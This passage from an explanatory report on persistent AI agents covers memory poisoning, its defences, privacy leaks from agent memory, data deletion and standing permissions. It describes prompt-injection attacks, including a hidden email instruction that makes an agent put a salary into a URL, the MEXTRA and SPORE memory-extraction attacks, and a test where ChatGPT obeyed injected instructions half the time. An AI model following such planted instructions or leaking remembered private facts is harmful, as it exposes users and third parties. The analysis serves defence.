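That chance is the same whether or not the provider wipes the agent, but wiping greatly reduces the number of days on which the agent works with hostile content in its state. With a wipe every night, each day has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰ chance of being affected, or about 1%, which gives an average of 0.9 affected days over 90 days. Without any wipe, day *d* is affected if any of the first 10*d* items succeeded. Adding 1 − 0.999¹⁰ᵈ over all 90 days gives an average of about 31 affected days.

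| Length of use | Chance of at least one success | Average affected days, wiped nightly | Average affected days, never wiped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7% | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 30 days | 26% | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| 90 days | 59% | 0.9 | 31 |

After a week, the persistent agent has about four times as many affected days as the one that starts clean, and after 90 days it has about 35 times as many. A wipe every seven days would cut the 31 affected days to about 3.5.

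A nightly wipe reduces the number of affected days more than a better model does. If training cuts the success rate of hostile instructions tenfold, to 0.01%, the chance of any success over 90 days falls to about 9%, and the persistent agent averages about 4 affected days. The agent with the weaker model and a nightly wipe averages 0.9 affected days.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that every item has the same chance of success, independently of the others. OpenAI described a 2025 test in which a user asked ChatGPT to go through the day's emails for information about the process for new employees. One email was an ordinary project update with hidden instructions to look up an employee's details and send them elsewhere. ChatGPT obeyed half the time, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *ChatGPTを「AIへのプロンプトインジェクションは防げない」前提で守る方法 OpenAIが解説* (2026). The test measured whether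 data left, not whether anything stayed in memory, but it shows that a carefully written email can succeed far more often than 0.1% of the time. If an agent meets just one item with a 50% chance of planting something, on a random day out of the 90, a persistent agent is affected for about 23 days on average and a wiped one for half a day.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly in the chat and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools or outside content. An agent that reads email all day mostly faces the second kind.

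Attempts are not independent when the agent sees the same text repeatedly. A model that resists a hostile advert on Monday will probably resist it on Tuesday, so 900 copies of one advert are less dangerous than 900 different attempts. A nightly wipe works best against hostile content that the agent sees only once. If an advert works and the agent visits that page every morning, wiping does little good because each visit infects the agent again.

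The figure of 31 days also assumes that nobody notices anything and that the planted content stays until the end. A user who spots a strange recommendation may end the infection early, and a memory system may drop or overwrite the planted note. An affected day may also pass without damage, because the system may not recall the content that day. The figure is therefore a high estimate of harm, and is more useful as a measure of how long the attacker has an opportunity to cause it.

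### Defences for stored content

#### Recording where a memory came from

Forcepoint suggests software should inspect each memory rather than accept it as fact. The software would store the memory with its origin, the type of source, whether the user has confirmed it and a risk score. Wording meant to shape future behaviour would raise the score, as would the sudden appearance of an unknown website, contact or supplier. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the software would hold back the new one and ask the user. Bank details and security contacts would get extra weight wherever they came from.

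This would probably have caught ABC Travel Support, a new supplier that claimed an official role. It would be less effective against "Headingley flat accepts cats", an ordinary claim from a lettings site the user had approved. The software also has to keep the label when it merges several notes into one. The cautious rule is to give the merged note the risk score of its least reliable source, but an agent that often browses the web would soon have risky labels on most of its notes. The user would then get so many requests for confirmation that she might stop reading them.

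#### Keeping untrusted content out

A stricter rule would save only what the user typed. That would stop attacks that arrive in web pages and emails, but it would also make the flat-hunting agent forget which landlords replied and which flats have gone, the facts it most needs the next day. Less strict filters exist, but they tend to have another purpose. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much*, a system called A-MAC decides what an agent may store based only on how useful the memory will be, and doesn't address poisoning.

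ChatGPT users can apply the strict rule to a single conversation by using a temporary chat. OpenAI says these chats do not create or update memories, so they are a sensible place to open a suspicious document. If the user leaves personalisation on, the chat can still draw on existing memories, including planted ones. Temporary chats also do not help when an agent chooses what to read while the user is away.

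#### Screening what goes in and out

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a free tool called Agent Memory Guard, which checks everything an agent writes to its memory or reads from it. The tool looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked passwords and personal data, changes to protected entries, and entries of unusual size. It can then allow, redact, quarantine or block each entry. In a test with 40 attacks and 15 harmless entries, it caught 37 attacks and raised no false alarms, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026).

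Two of the three misses were access keys slightly longer than the tool's pattern allowed, and the third was an entry just under the size limit. The absence of false alarms is weak evidence of accuracy because the test included only 15 harmless entries. A tool that wrongly flags up to about 18% of normal memories would still pass such a test more than one time in twenty. The rules are also public, and an attacker can encode or split sensitive text to avoid them. The project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, calls the current detectors "a first layer". They are good at catching text that looks suspicious, but a calmly worded, plausible falsehood about a travel firm contains no access key or odd formatting, so the tool might well let it through.

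#### Review by the user

Users can judge some memories better than any software can. Pulipaka and colleagues planted false memories about the user, and the user is the best person to notice that she never said she prefers a certain bank. She is much less able to judge a memory that a landlord in Headingley accepts cats.

User review is a weak defence for dots because users can't see a dot's individual memories, and so can't correct them. Even for ordinary ChatGPT memory, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that OpenAI acknowledges the summary page may not show everything ChatGPT remembers.

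#### Returning to a clean copy

Agent Memory Guard can save snapshots of an agent's memory and restore one from before an attack. Some providers can do the same for a whole machine. Choosing which date to restore is difficult. In the 90-day example, agents with hostile content in their state on the last day have carried it for 52 days on average. If the provider keeps snapshots for only 30 days, about three quarters of these agents have no clean snapshot left.

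Restoring a snapshot from 52 days earlier also removes 52 days of good work. The provider could then add recent files back one at a time, but someone would have to check each one first. Snapshots work best when an attack is detected quickly, which is difficult with poisoning because it is designed to be slow.

#### Cutting outbound connections

OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode to keep stolen data from leaving, on the assumption that hostile text will sometimes get through. OpenAI first offered this optional setting to enterprise customers in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in early June, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* reports. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*, the setting limits web browsing to cached pages, prevents ChatGPT from downloading files for data analysis,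 and turns off deep research and agent mode. It also limits connected apps on personal accounts to data that OpenAI has already copied, so ChatGPT cannot query them live or change anything in them.

These blocks are useful because they don't depend on the model's judgement. A model that follows instructions in a hostile email still cannot open a connection that the surrounding software does not allow. Simon Willison, who popularised the term prompt injection, welcomed the setting for this reason, but added that its existence implies that ordinary ChatGPT cannot fully stop a determined attempt to steal data.

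ChatGPT's normal defences also include a milder check called Safe Url. When ChatGPT detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it asks the user to confirm or looks for another way, according to @IT. OpenAI compares this with customer service, where a company caps the refunds its staff can give because it assumes callers will sometimes fool them.

Lockdown Mode doesn't change how memory works, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex. A hostile document the user uploads can therefore still plant a memory. If the user later turns the setting off to use an app, the memory is still there and the outbound connections are open again. The setting also doesn't help much in the ABC Travel Support case, because the attack doesn't need to send any data out. The assistant gives bad advice, and the user himself makes the call and pays.

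The setting is a good choice for a lawyer who wants to discuss confidential files with ChatGPT. It doesn't suit someone who wants an agent to arrange viewings, because it blocks the live connections and changes to apps the agent needs.

### Memory off in 2025, on in 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without memory in July 2025. The AI Agent Index gives no reason for the decision, but the likely one is that memory would have made a prompt injection more harmful. An attacker could have stolen more private information, including things the user had told ChatGPT months earlier, and could have left instructions for the next session.

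Other parts of the launch also suggest caution. The agent's terminal had only limited network access, according to its system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned users not to rely on the agent for important tasks or anything involving a lot of personal information. In his example, reported by The Decoder, a user tells the agent to deal with her email and take any action it needs, and a malicious message might then expose her data. Leaving memory off was a precaution that made the agent somewhat less convenient, but it could still do its job because it waited for a request each time.

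The owner of a dot, OpenAI's always-on AI agent, expects it to remember a goal for weeks, so OpenAI turned memory on and relies on other protections. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins, rules that the owner can set and a separate check before a dot acts. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* adds that the safeguards should pause or stop a dot's work when they detect malicious instructions or behaviour. The Bulgarian site Vesti.bg's *OpenAI пуска dots* says OpenAI also tested dots with hidden instructions and with attacks meant to extract confidential information, but it reports no success rates.

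Most of these measures limit what a dot can do or reach, which can prevent a good deal of harm. If a planted instruction tells a dot to forward the user's payslips, for example, a check can still stop the dot from sending them. The measures are less suited to removing the instruction from memory, so the check may have to block it more than once. False facts are even harder to guard against, because if a planted memory leads a dot to recommend the wrong travel firm, the dot has taken no sensitive action that a check could refuse.

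The read-only rule for background research has a similar gap. The rule also stops the dot from controlling its browser or computer during that time, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, but the dot can still read a hostile email. OpenAI does not specify in its description whether the dot can also save a memory during this time. If it can, the email's content can reach a session the next morning, when the dot has its full set of tools, and the rule would only delay the attack. OpenAI could close this gap by keeping notes from background research in a separate store until the owner has looked at them.

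An owner can reset the dot, which deletes its conversations, memories and scheduled tasks, according to Vesti.bg. Disconnecting an app is not enough, because the dot keeps the data it has already received from that app. A reset is the closest thing a dot has to the clean start of 2025, but the owner must first suspect that something is wrong, and the reset deletes three weeks of correct memories along with one false one.

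## Personal data that accumulates in memory

An agent's memory can harm its user even if every entry is true and no attacker has tampered with it. By day 21 of the flat search in Leeds, the agent has notes on the user's budget, working days and taste in flats, and it can read her email and calendar. Most of these facts are harmless alone, and she chose to share many of them. But the agent can combine them to infer something she never told it, or repeat them to the wrong person, and somebody else may get hold of the whole collection.

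### Facts the user never stated

Suppose the user lives alone but wants a second bedroom. Her calendar has an appointment every fortnight at an address in the city centre, and a web search shows that the address is a fertility clinic. In one chat she asks which parts of Leeds have good nurseries. She has never told the agent that she hopes to have a child, but a model can easily guess it from these details together. If the software saves the guess as "planning to start a family", the agent may use it to choose flats or, worse, mention it to a landlord.

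The guess may also be wrong, since she could be visiting the clinic as its accountant. She is unlikely to correct a wrong guess because she doesn't know the agent made it. She may not find it in ChatGPT's memory summary, which OpenAI says can omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary" or derived from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable, but a guess about fertility treatment seems likely to count. If the guess is in a dot's own memory, she cannot view it.

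Memory makes such guesses easier because the clues can come from different conversations. A chatbot without memory would have only the question about nurseries. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for privacy risks hidden across an agent's sessions.

A filter that checks each memory as the software saves it would probably miss this problem, because a wish for two bedrooms isn't sensitive on its own. Checking combinations quickly becomes impractical, since 200 memories form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Checking what the agent is about to write or send is more realistic, because at that point there is one text to examine and the recipient is known.

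### Details in the wrong setting

In the spring, a man asks ChatGPT how to fit his epilepsy medication around shift work. In the autumn, he asks his agent to email a client to move a meeting. The agent finds the reason in its memory and tells the client that he has an appointment with his neurologist. This is true and makes the email more convincing, but he didn't want the client to know, and he can't take it back.

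Researchers often analyse such cases with *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting. The man's diagnosis belongs in a message to his pharmacist but not in one to his client. An agent that never mentioned anyone's health would keep the diagnosis from the client, but it would also be useless for booking the neurologist.

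CIMemories, a benchmark that Mireshghallah and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models share remembered personal facts only in appropriate settings. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the benchmark gives a model detailed memories about invented people, then sets it tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. It labels whether the model should share each fact in each task. For example, giving the bank someone's medical history counts as a violation.

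*It Takes Two* (2026) tests Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, on this benchmark. The score is cumulative, so a fact counts as leaked once the model has revealed it in any task where it didn't belong. After 48 tasks, the original model had leaked about 26% of the facts. An existing training method lowered this to about 21%, and the paper's own method kept it below 5%.

A cumulative score cannot fall, so some growth over 48 tasks was inevitable. The model is far smaller than the ones behind dots or Muse, so 26% is a poor estimate of how often those agents leak. The gap between 26% and 5% is more useful, because it suggests that training can make even a small model much better at judging what to share.

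*Privacy Collapse* found that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can damage this judgement even when the examples are benign. A model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start volunteering what it remembers, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. This is a particular concern for persistent agents, because their makers want them to bring up useful information without being asked. A provider that trains an agent to do this should repeat its privacy tests afterwards.

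The risk of a leak also grows with the number of private facts in the model's input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 0.5% chance of wrongly including any one private fact in an email, independently of the others. With 10 such facts in its input, about 5% of its emails contain at least one leak. With 50 facts, about 22% do, and with 200, about 63% do. The same model can therefore leak more often after a year than in its first week, because its input contains more private facts. Software that loads only a few relevant memories for each task slows this growth.

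Software can load fewer memories by dividing them by subject. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) studies whether reorganising memories, without changing their content, reduces unintended use. If the software keeps health and work apart and loads only the work group, the diagnosis isn't available when the model writes to the client. ChatGPT has a similar option, project-only memory, which lets chats inside a project refer to each other but not to anything outside it. This suits a self-contained project better than a search for a flat, which needs the user's work calendar, bank documents and preferences about living with cats.

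The same paper criticises CIMemories because many of the benchmark's memories make sense only alongside others, and because its public version lacks labels for much of the data, which makes results hard to reproduce. The paper's main experiments therefore used *PersistBench* (2026), which tests for leaks between different areas of a person's life and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The missing labels are a good reason to treat differences of a few percentage points on CIMemories with caution, but the gap reported in *It Takes Two* is much larger.

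### Exposure of the whole store

The agent may also reveal its memories to an attacker. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) presents MEXTRA, an attack that uses carefully written prompts to make an agent reveal stored records of earlier requests. MEXTRA can generate these prompts automatically and adapt them to how much the attacker knows about the agent. The agents tested were vulnerable, but they stored all users' records together. The paper acknowledges that separating records by user and by session would limit what an attacker could reach. Like MINJA, the attack is therefore much less relevant to a dot, which has only one owner.

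Separation helps less when the attacker controls a tool that the owner's agent uses. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) tests this route with an attack called SPORE. The agent has legitimate access to its owner's memories and exchanges information with the tool during ordinary work. The attack persists between sessions through the agent's memory, so it can collect different records over time. It extracted up to 80% of the records with no limit on how many times the user triggered it, and 47% with only 20 triggers. In systems with several users, it could also link records to particular people through the sign-in process.

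These are laboratory results, and the 80% is a best case, but 20 triggers is not many for a persistent agent. If the user in Leeds added a hostile travel-time tool and each weekday's search triggered the attack once, the attack would reach 20 triggers in four weeks. Keeping her records separate from other people's would not stop this, because the agent retrieves her own records on her behalf.

Someone who breaks into the user's account has an easier job, because they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about the user, just as the user can. Without memory, an intruder might have to read years of chats to find the diagnosis or the clinic appointments. Memory condenses that material into a short account of the person, which is also why the user finds it useful.

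A breach of the provider's systems could expose many users at once, and a court or public authority could order the provider to hand over the data it holds. Careful prompting by the user does not protect against either, because neither depends on persuading the agent to do anything. The provider can keep less data or encrypt it so that the provider itself cannot decrypt it. The user can also delete data she no longer needs, although this takes more work than it may seem.

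### What deletion removes

Suppose the user in Leeds told ChatGPT in March that she has asthma, and the software saved this as a memory. She later uploaded a letter from her doctor and let ChatGPT read her Gmail, which contains messages from the clinic. In December she wants all of it deleted. OpenAI's help pages describe what most of the steps in the table do. The last row relies on Vesti.bg's report.

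| What she does | What it removes or stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the chat | The chat disappears from her view immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | A saved memory made from the chat |
| Deletes the saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory to personalise answers | The chat where she mentioned asthma; logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to her asthma less | The chat, file or email it came from |
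| Turns off Reference chat history | Information remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats themselves and her saved memories |
| Disconnects Gmail | ChatGPT's future access to her mailbox | Past conversations that used her emails |
| Resets her dot | Its conversations, memories and scheduled tasks | Files and sign-ins on its cloud computer: unknown |

The most likely mistake for a user who wants ChatGPT to forget her asthma is deleting only the saved memory. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, so it may still refer to her asthma from the March conversation where she mentioned it. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to remove it from any other place where it appears. Turning Memory off is not a substitute, because ChatGPT may form new memories from the chats she kept if she turns it on again later.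 Archiving a chat doesn't help either, because the chat stays in her account.

She would have to deal with the doctor's letter separately. OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload?* lists deleting the chat as one way to delete a file uploaded there. Any part of the letter that ChatGPT has brought into a conversation remains accessible as long as that conversation exists. She may also have a copy in Library, ChatGPT's file store, and would have to delete it there.

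Chats and saved memories are deleted on separate timetables. If a user deletes a chat on 1 December but only notices and deletes the saved memory on 20 December, OpenAI may keep a log of that memory until 19 January. This 30-day period is the stated maximum for ordinary cases, so the data may disappear sooner.

#### The exceptions

OpenAI makes exceptions to the 30-day limit for legal reasons and for data it has de-identified by removing the details that connect it to a person. Removing a name is often not enough, because very few people have, for example, asthma, one cat, a budget of £1,200 and an appointment to view a particular flat in Headingley. The protection depends on how many of these details OpenAI removes.

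The legal exception is harder for users to predict because it can depend on a dispute that doesn't involve them. OpenAI warns on its page about uploaded files that recent legal developments may affect retention for certain services. A court order requiring a company to preserve records can in effect suspend a deletion the user has already requested.

Safety is another reason for keeping data. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company can keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety, even though the chat never appears in the user's history. Turning off Memory also doesn't stop what OpenAI describes as limited uses of context in rare, high-risk situations, which are separate from personalisation.

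Employees have less control over retention than people with personal accounts. *ChatGPT Agents*, Slack's listing for an OpenAI app that brings workspace agents into Slack, says that a customer's administrators decide how long to keep its data, with a minimum of 90 days. OpenAI removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. An employee who mentions a health problem to a workspace agent should therefore expect the conversation, unless it is deleted, to be kept for as long as her employer has chosen.

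#### Deleting a dot's memories

A dot keeps what it has already learned even after its owner turns off ChatGPT's Memory or disconnects Gmail. The owner also cannot delete a single memory, such as one about asthma.

A reset does more, but the user shouldn't assume that it also removes her payslips from the disk or her sign-ins from the browser. She would be wise to ask the dot to delete the files, clear the cookies and disconnect the apps before she resets it, since the dot may be her most convenient way of finding the files. Resetting the dot to remove a single fact about her health also erases everything it has learned about flats, which is a strong reason for OpenAI to let owners delete individual memories.

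Keeping the data on her own device would not guarantee complete deletion either. *Researchers develop a new forensic tool that can recover deleted AI chats* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a tool from Georgia Tech can recover deleted conversations from local AI apps and rebuild them into a working session. The finding concerns apps that run on the device, not cloud services such as ChatGPT. An investigator or thief would presumably need the device, so the risk is narrower than a breach at a provider, but someone selling an old phone would still face it.

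### Training and advertising

OpenAI says it may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Users can turn this off under Data controls. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces. It also doesn't train on temporary chats unless the user saves them, in which case the account's ordinary setting applies.

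The training setting and the memory setting are independent. The user in Leeds can let her agent remember her asthma while refusing to let OpenAI train on it, a sensible combination for most people who want a persistent agent. Choosing it early protects more of her data. India TV News' *ChatGPT Privacy Center rolling out soon* notes that turning training off applies to future chats and doesn't delete earlier ones. Deleting a chat doesn't undo training that has already used it, because the model doesn't store the chat as a separate record that can be removed.

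The link between memory and advertising is less clear. India TV News reports that the Privacy Center, a guide to ChatGPT's settings, puts memory and personalised ads together in a section called "Personalised chats and ads". The section shows that ChatGPT has controls for personalised ads where the feature is available, but not whether the software uses memories to choose the ads or whether a dot's memories are treated the same way as ChatGPT's.

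The answer matters because an advert can reveal an inference. If the user in Leeds started seeing adverts for prams while sharing her screen with colleagues, the adverts would reveal the software's guess to them. A clear rule against using health and family matters to select adverts would prevent this, as long as it covered guesses as well as facts the user had stated.

### People who never agreed

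The landlord of a flat in Headingley emails the user, a possible tenant, that he wants to let it quickly because he is getting divorced. Her AI agent reads the email and may save "landlord divorcing, might accept less rent". The note is useful for negotiating the lease, so there is good reason to keep it in memory. But the landlord doesn't know that an AI agent reads her mail.

ChatGPT's memory can draw on a connected Gmail account, and other people wrote much of the email in a mailbox. A colleague might explain why she will be on leave, or the user's mother might share her test results. Calendars and shared documents contain similar details. In Meta's example, described earlier, Muse remembers the dietary restrictions of the user's friends, which may reveal a friend's religion or illness.

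All the controls described so far belong to the account holder. She can switch off Memory, refuse training or delete a chat, but the landlord has no settings to change. ChatGPT may list an email among the sources of an answer, but it shows the list only to her. If he later asks her to forget what he wrote, she can delete his email from Gmail, but that won't remove it from conversations that have already used it. If her dot has saved the note, she can remove it only by resetting the dot.

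The training setting may also affect the landlord. When it is on, OpenAI may use remembered information, which can include details from a connected mailbox, to improve its models. Unless a separate rule excludes those details, information about the landlord's divorce could be used for training because his prospective tenant left the setting unchanged.

An agent with persistent memory extracts the one personal detail from a landlord's email about rent and keeps it in a form it can use months later in an unrelated task. Storing the email is not new, since the landlord's email provider already had it on a server, and people have always kept letters and gossiped about what was in them. But few people would have the time or interest to extract and keep such details for every correspondent.

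The landlord may also appear in the memories of several users' agents. If 10 applicants who write to him use agents from the same company, that company may hold 10 separate notes about his divorce. Keeping users' data apart prevents one applicant from reading another's notes, but it also means that no single user can show him everything the company holds about him or delete it all.

The landlord could contact OpenAI himself. BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT* describes OpenAI's Privacy Portal, where people can ask the company to remove stored personal data, and some laws give people a right to erasure. But he would first have to suspect that an agent had read his email, and OpenAI would have to find a note that might identify him only as "landlord".

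Providers could reduce the problem by treating facts about other people as temporary. The agent would keep the landlord's reason for letting the flat while the search continued, then delete it when the user signed a lease. Forgetting a friend's nut allergy before the next dinner could be dangerous, so the agent could ask its user whether to keep details like that. The friend would still be left out of the decision, but the user knows her and could ask her.

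### Google's plan for encrypted memory

In September 2026 Google announced a plan to add memory that it would be unable to read to Private AI Compute, its cloud platform for processing sensitive data with Gemini models. According to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, the platform had previously erased all context at the end of each task. Google now wants it to retain context across sessions and devices.

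Each user's data would be stored encrypted in the cloud, and the keys would exist only on the user's devices. When the model needed a memory, the device would open an encrypted channel to a *secure enclave*, an area of the server isolated by hardware from the rest of the system. The enclave would temporarily decrypt the data, process the request, save any new context and encrypt everything again. Before sending anything, the device could check that the server was running authentic, unaltered software. Google has published a tamper-proof record of that software so that outsiders can check it too.

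If the design works as described, a thief or Google employee who copied the storage would get only unreadable data, and Google could not decrypt the stored copy to comply with a demand for readable memories. This is stronger protection than a promise not to look, because it doesn't depend on the company keeping that promise or a court respecting it. It might also simplify deletion. If the only keys are on the user's devices, destroying them would make every stored copy unreadable at once, including any backups.

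This design can leave an unattended agent without access to its memory. If the only keys are on the user's phone, the enclave cannot open the memory when the phone is switched off or has a flat battery, though a phone left charging overnight might be able to supply the key. A user who lost all her devices would also lose the stored memories unless Google offered a way to recover the keys, and any recovery method would give attackers another target.

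The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company NCC Group assessed the older platform between April and September 2025 and found a flaw in the relay that hides where requests come from. By studying timing, an attacker could "unmask" users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users makes the signal noisy. The flaw affected users' anonymity rather than their stored data, and the assessment took place before Google announced the memory plan. Google has since published results from an independent audit alongside the plan and invited privacy researchers to examine the design. Such checks will matter more once the enclaves handle months of a person's data rather than a single request.

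Encryption doesn't protect memories when the agent is misled into revealing them. The model has to read memories to use them, so the enclave decrypts them whenever it receives a valid request. If a hostile email causes the model to put the user's diagnosis in a reply, the encryption has still worked as intended, because the agent was authorised to read the data. Encryption also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as telling a client about the neurologist. It would give the landlord some protection from thieves, but his divorce would still be recorded in the memory of someone else's agent, and he wouldn't hold the key.

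Google presented all this as a plan. One of its examples was looking up assembly instructions on a laptop after viewing them through smart glasses. Help Net Security reported that the examples illustrated what the design could allow and were not yet available features.

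## Standing permissions, passwords and approvals

On day 22 the user in Leeds signed a lease, but her agent can still read her email. She connected the mailbox three weeks earlier and has had no reason to check that setting since. The connection is a *standing permission*, which she grants once and which lasts until it expires or she withdraws it. Wiping the agent's computer every night might not end it, because the connection may belong to her account rather than to the machine.

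### Access that outlives its task

Connected apps, browser sign-ins and saved passwords can outlast the task they were set up for. An app connection usually lasts until the user withdraws it. Each website sets how long a sign-in lasts, so a bank may end it after a few idle minutes while a shop keeps it for months. A saved password works until somebody changes it, although a dot needs its owner's approval to use it.

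Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* points out that a dot can use the connections its owner has already made in ChatGPT. If she connected Gmail last year to find a receipt, her new dot may start with access to her mailbox. ChatGPT searched her email when she asked it a question, but a dot with the same permission can go through it while she is asleep, and she may never have considered whether she wanted that.

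Access can also be much shorter. SiliconANGLE's *1Password extends OpenAI collaboration with Codex MCP server for just-in-time credential access* (2026) describes a link between 1Password and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, that loads a password or key when a program needs it and discards it after use. The user has to prove her identity when the password or key is loaded. This works well for a programmer at her desk, but an agent that checks lettings sites at six in the morning would have to wait for its owner to wake up, and she might lose the best flat because of the delay.

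### One sign-in, from request to expiry

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI began letting dots sign in to "supported websites" with saved logins, Xcelcor reports. Users can keep these logins in ChatGPT's password manager, in 1Password or on their phones. The Indian Express mentioned saved passwords at the September launch, so some version of the feature may be older. As of 3 December, OpenAI had not published a list of supported websites.

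Suppose the dot in Leeds finds a promising flat on a lettings site it has never visited. If its owner has left the cloud browser on "Always ask", the dot asks her before it opens the site. OpenAI advises against the alternative, "Always allow". The site shows the full advert only to registered users, so the dot then asks to sign in.

The owner selects the saved login in 1Password, checks the website's address there and approves. 1Password fills in the password, which OpenAI says the model doesn't see, and the site's cookie keeps the dot signed in when it returns the next morning. If the site keeps sign-ins valid for 30 days, one approval covers about 21 weekday visits. The dot needs her approval again after that, or sooner if she ends the sign-in by clearing the site's cookies.

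Her check of the address is important because a fake lettings site can copy a real one's logo and layout, but not its address. Password managers help because they usually match logins to addresses, but she can override a missing match if she is in a hurry.

An owner without a saved login can type her password into a form that ChatGPT shows her. According to OpenAI, the form passes the password to the browser without showing it to the model, and ChatGPT doesn't store it. Neither a saved login nor the form protects a password that she pastes into the chat or writes in a document. With a persistent agent, a pasted password could stay in the chat history for months.

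Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* reports that 1Password grants an agent access only to approved items and only for one session. But OpenAI says the dot stays signed in until the website's session expires. Both statements can be true, because 1Password controls the use of the password while the website controls how long the sign-in lasts.

MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026) reports that 1Password shows the user which login Claude is requesting and why, and that access ends with the task. The website's session probably stays open in the browser unless something else ends it, though a user could easily assume that Claude has signed out.

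### What a hidden password does not prevent

Hiding the password from the model is well worth doing, because a model that has never seen it can't repeat it in an email, save it in memory or give it to a hostile web page. Many people use one password on several sites, so a leak at a lettings site could expose their email account as well.

But the website gives a signed-in agent the same powers as its owner. In the lettings account, the dot could read her old applications, write to landlords, withdraw an offer or replace her phone number without knowing the password. Engadget makes a similar point about ordinary errors, such as ordering the wrong product or booking a holiday that the user can't cancel.

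OpenAI limits some of these powers. The owner has to take over the browser for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, and OpenAI designed the dot to ask before a payment or booking. These limits depend on OpenAI's software recognising what a button does. It can easily recognise a "Transfer" button on a bank's page, but it might miss that "Continue" on the third page of a rental application commits the owner to a holding fee.

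A connection with narrower powers avoids this problem. In November 2026 Anthropic added a feature that lets Claude analyse a user's bank and card accounts. MacRumors reports that its access is read-only, so Claude can't make a payment through that connection even if it misunderstands a request or follows a hostile instruction. Few websites offer a read-only sign-in, so an app connection is often the better choice when the owner only wants the agent to view information.

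The password manager is itself a target. In November 2026, 1Password said that someone had breached an employee's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and exposed some customers' names and email addresses, but that the contents of customers' vaults were safe. A fraudster could still use a list of 1Password customers to send them fake requests to approve a login.

### Harmless permissions that combine

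Simon Willison considers an agent dangerous when it has access to private data, reads content that outsiders can write, and can send information out. With this combination, which he calls the "lethal trifecta", an outsider can write an instruction in that content, and the agent may follow it and send out the private data.

Suppose the user in Leeds is considering whether to let a new agent, whose memory and disk are empty, read her email, open websites and send messages. Each permission seems reasonable for a flat search. The table applies Willison's test to the three permissions, one at a time and in pairs.

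| Permissions | Private data | Text from outsiders | A way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Yes | Yes, anyone can write to her | No |
| Open websites | No | Yes | Yes, through the addresses it opens |
| Send messages | No | No | Yes |
| Read email and open websites | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read email and send messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open websites and send messages | No | Yes | Yes |

The pair of permissions most likely to surprise her is reading email and opening websites, because neither seems to involve sending anything. But OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can contain information besides the destination. When a browser requests a page, it sends the full address to the website, which commonly records it.

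An attacker could therefore email her, posing as a letting agency, with hidden instructions for her agent to confirm a viewing by opening a page on the agency's website with the applicant's salary added to the end of the address. The agent finds the salary in a payslip in her mailbox and opens an address ending in "salary=31400". The attacker can then read the salary in the website's log, even if the page is blank. OpenAI has built safeguards against this particular attack, including the check described earlier that looks for information about to leave a conversation.

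When the agent's memory and disk are empty, two of the six rows meet all three conditions. After three weeks of work, its notes and files contain private data, so every answer in the second column becomes "yes". Four rows now meet all three conditions, including the one where the agent can only open websites. Even if the user disconnects her email to make the agent safer, her payslips could still be on its disk.

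Permission menus and warnings tend to cover one feature at a time. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) describes the "Elevated Risk" labels that OpenAI puts on some features in ChatGPT and Codex. The label for Codex's network access, for example, explains what changes when a user grants it and what the risks are. This is useful, but the risk of network access also depends on what else the agent can read.

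*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that agents like OpenClaw are insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, independent action, extensions and privileged access in one loop. It treats this as a software engineering problem rather than a fault in one product. One engineering solution is to divide the work between two agents. The first, with no private data, could read lettings sites and fill in a fixed form with the rent, the number of bedrooms and whether the flat accepts cats. The second, with access to email but not to the web, would see only the completed form. This makes it harder for a hostile instruction on a site to reach the second agent, because a field that accepts only a number has no room for one. The form can also leave out useful details, such as a remark that the landlord prefers tenants who can move in before Christmas.

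### The controls on a dot's actions

OpenAI places several controls on what a dot can do with its owner's access. They work at different points and have different weaknesses.

| Control | What it decides | Who or what enforces it | How it can fail |
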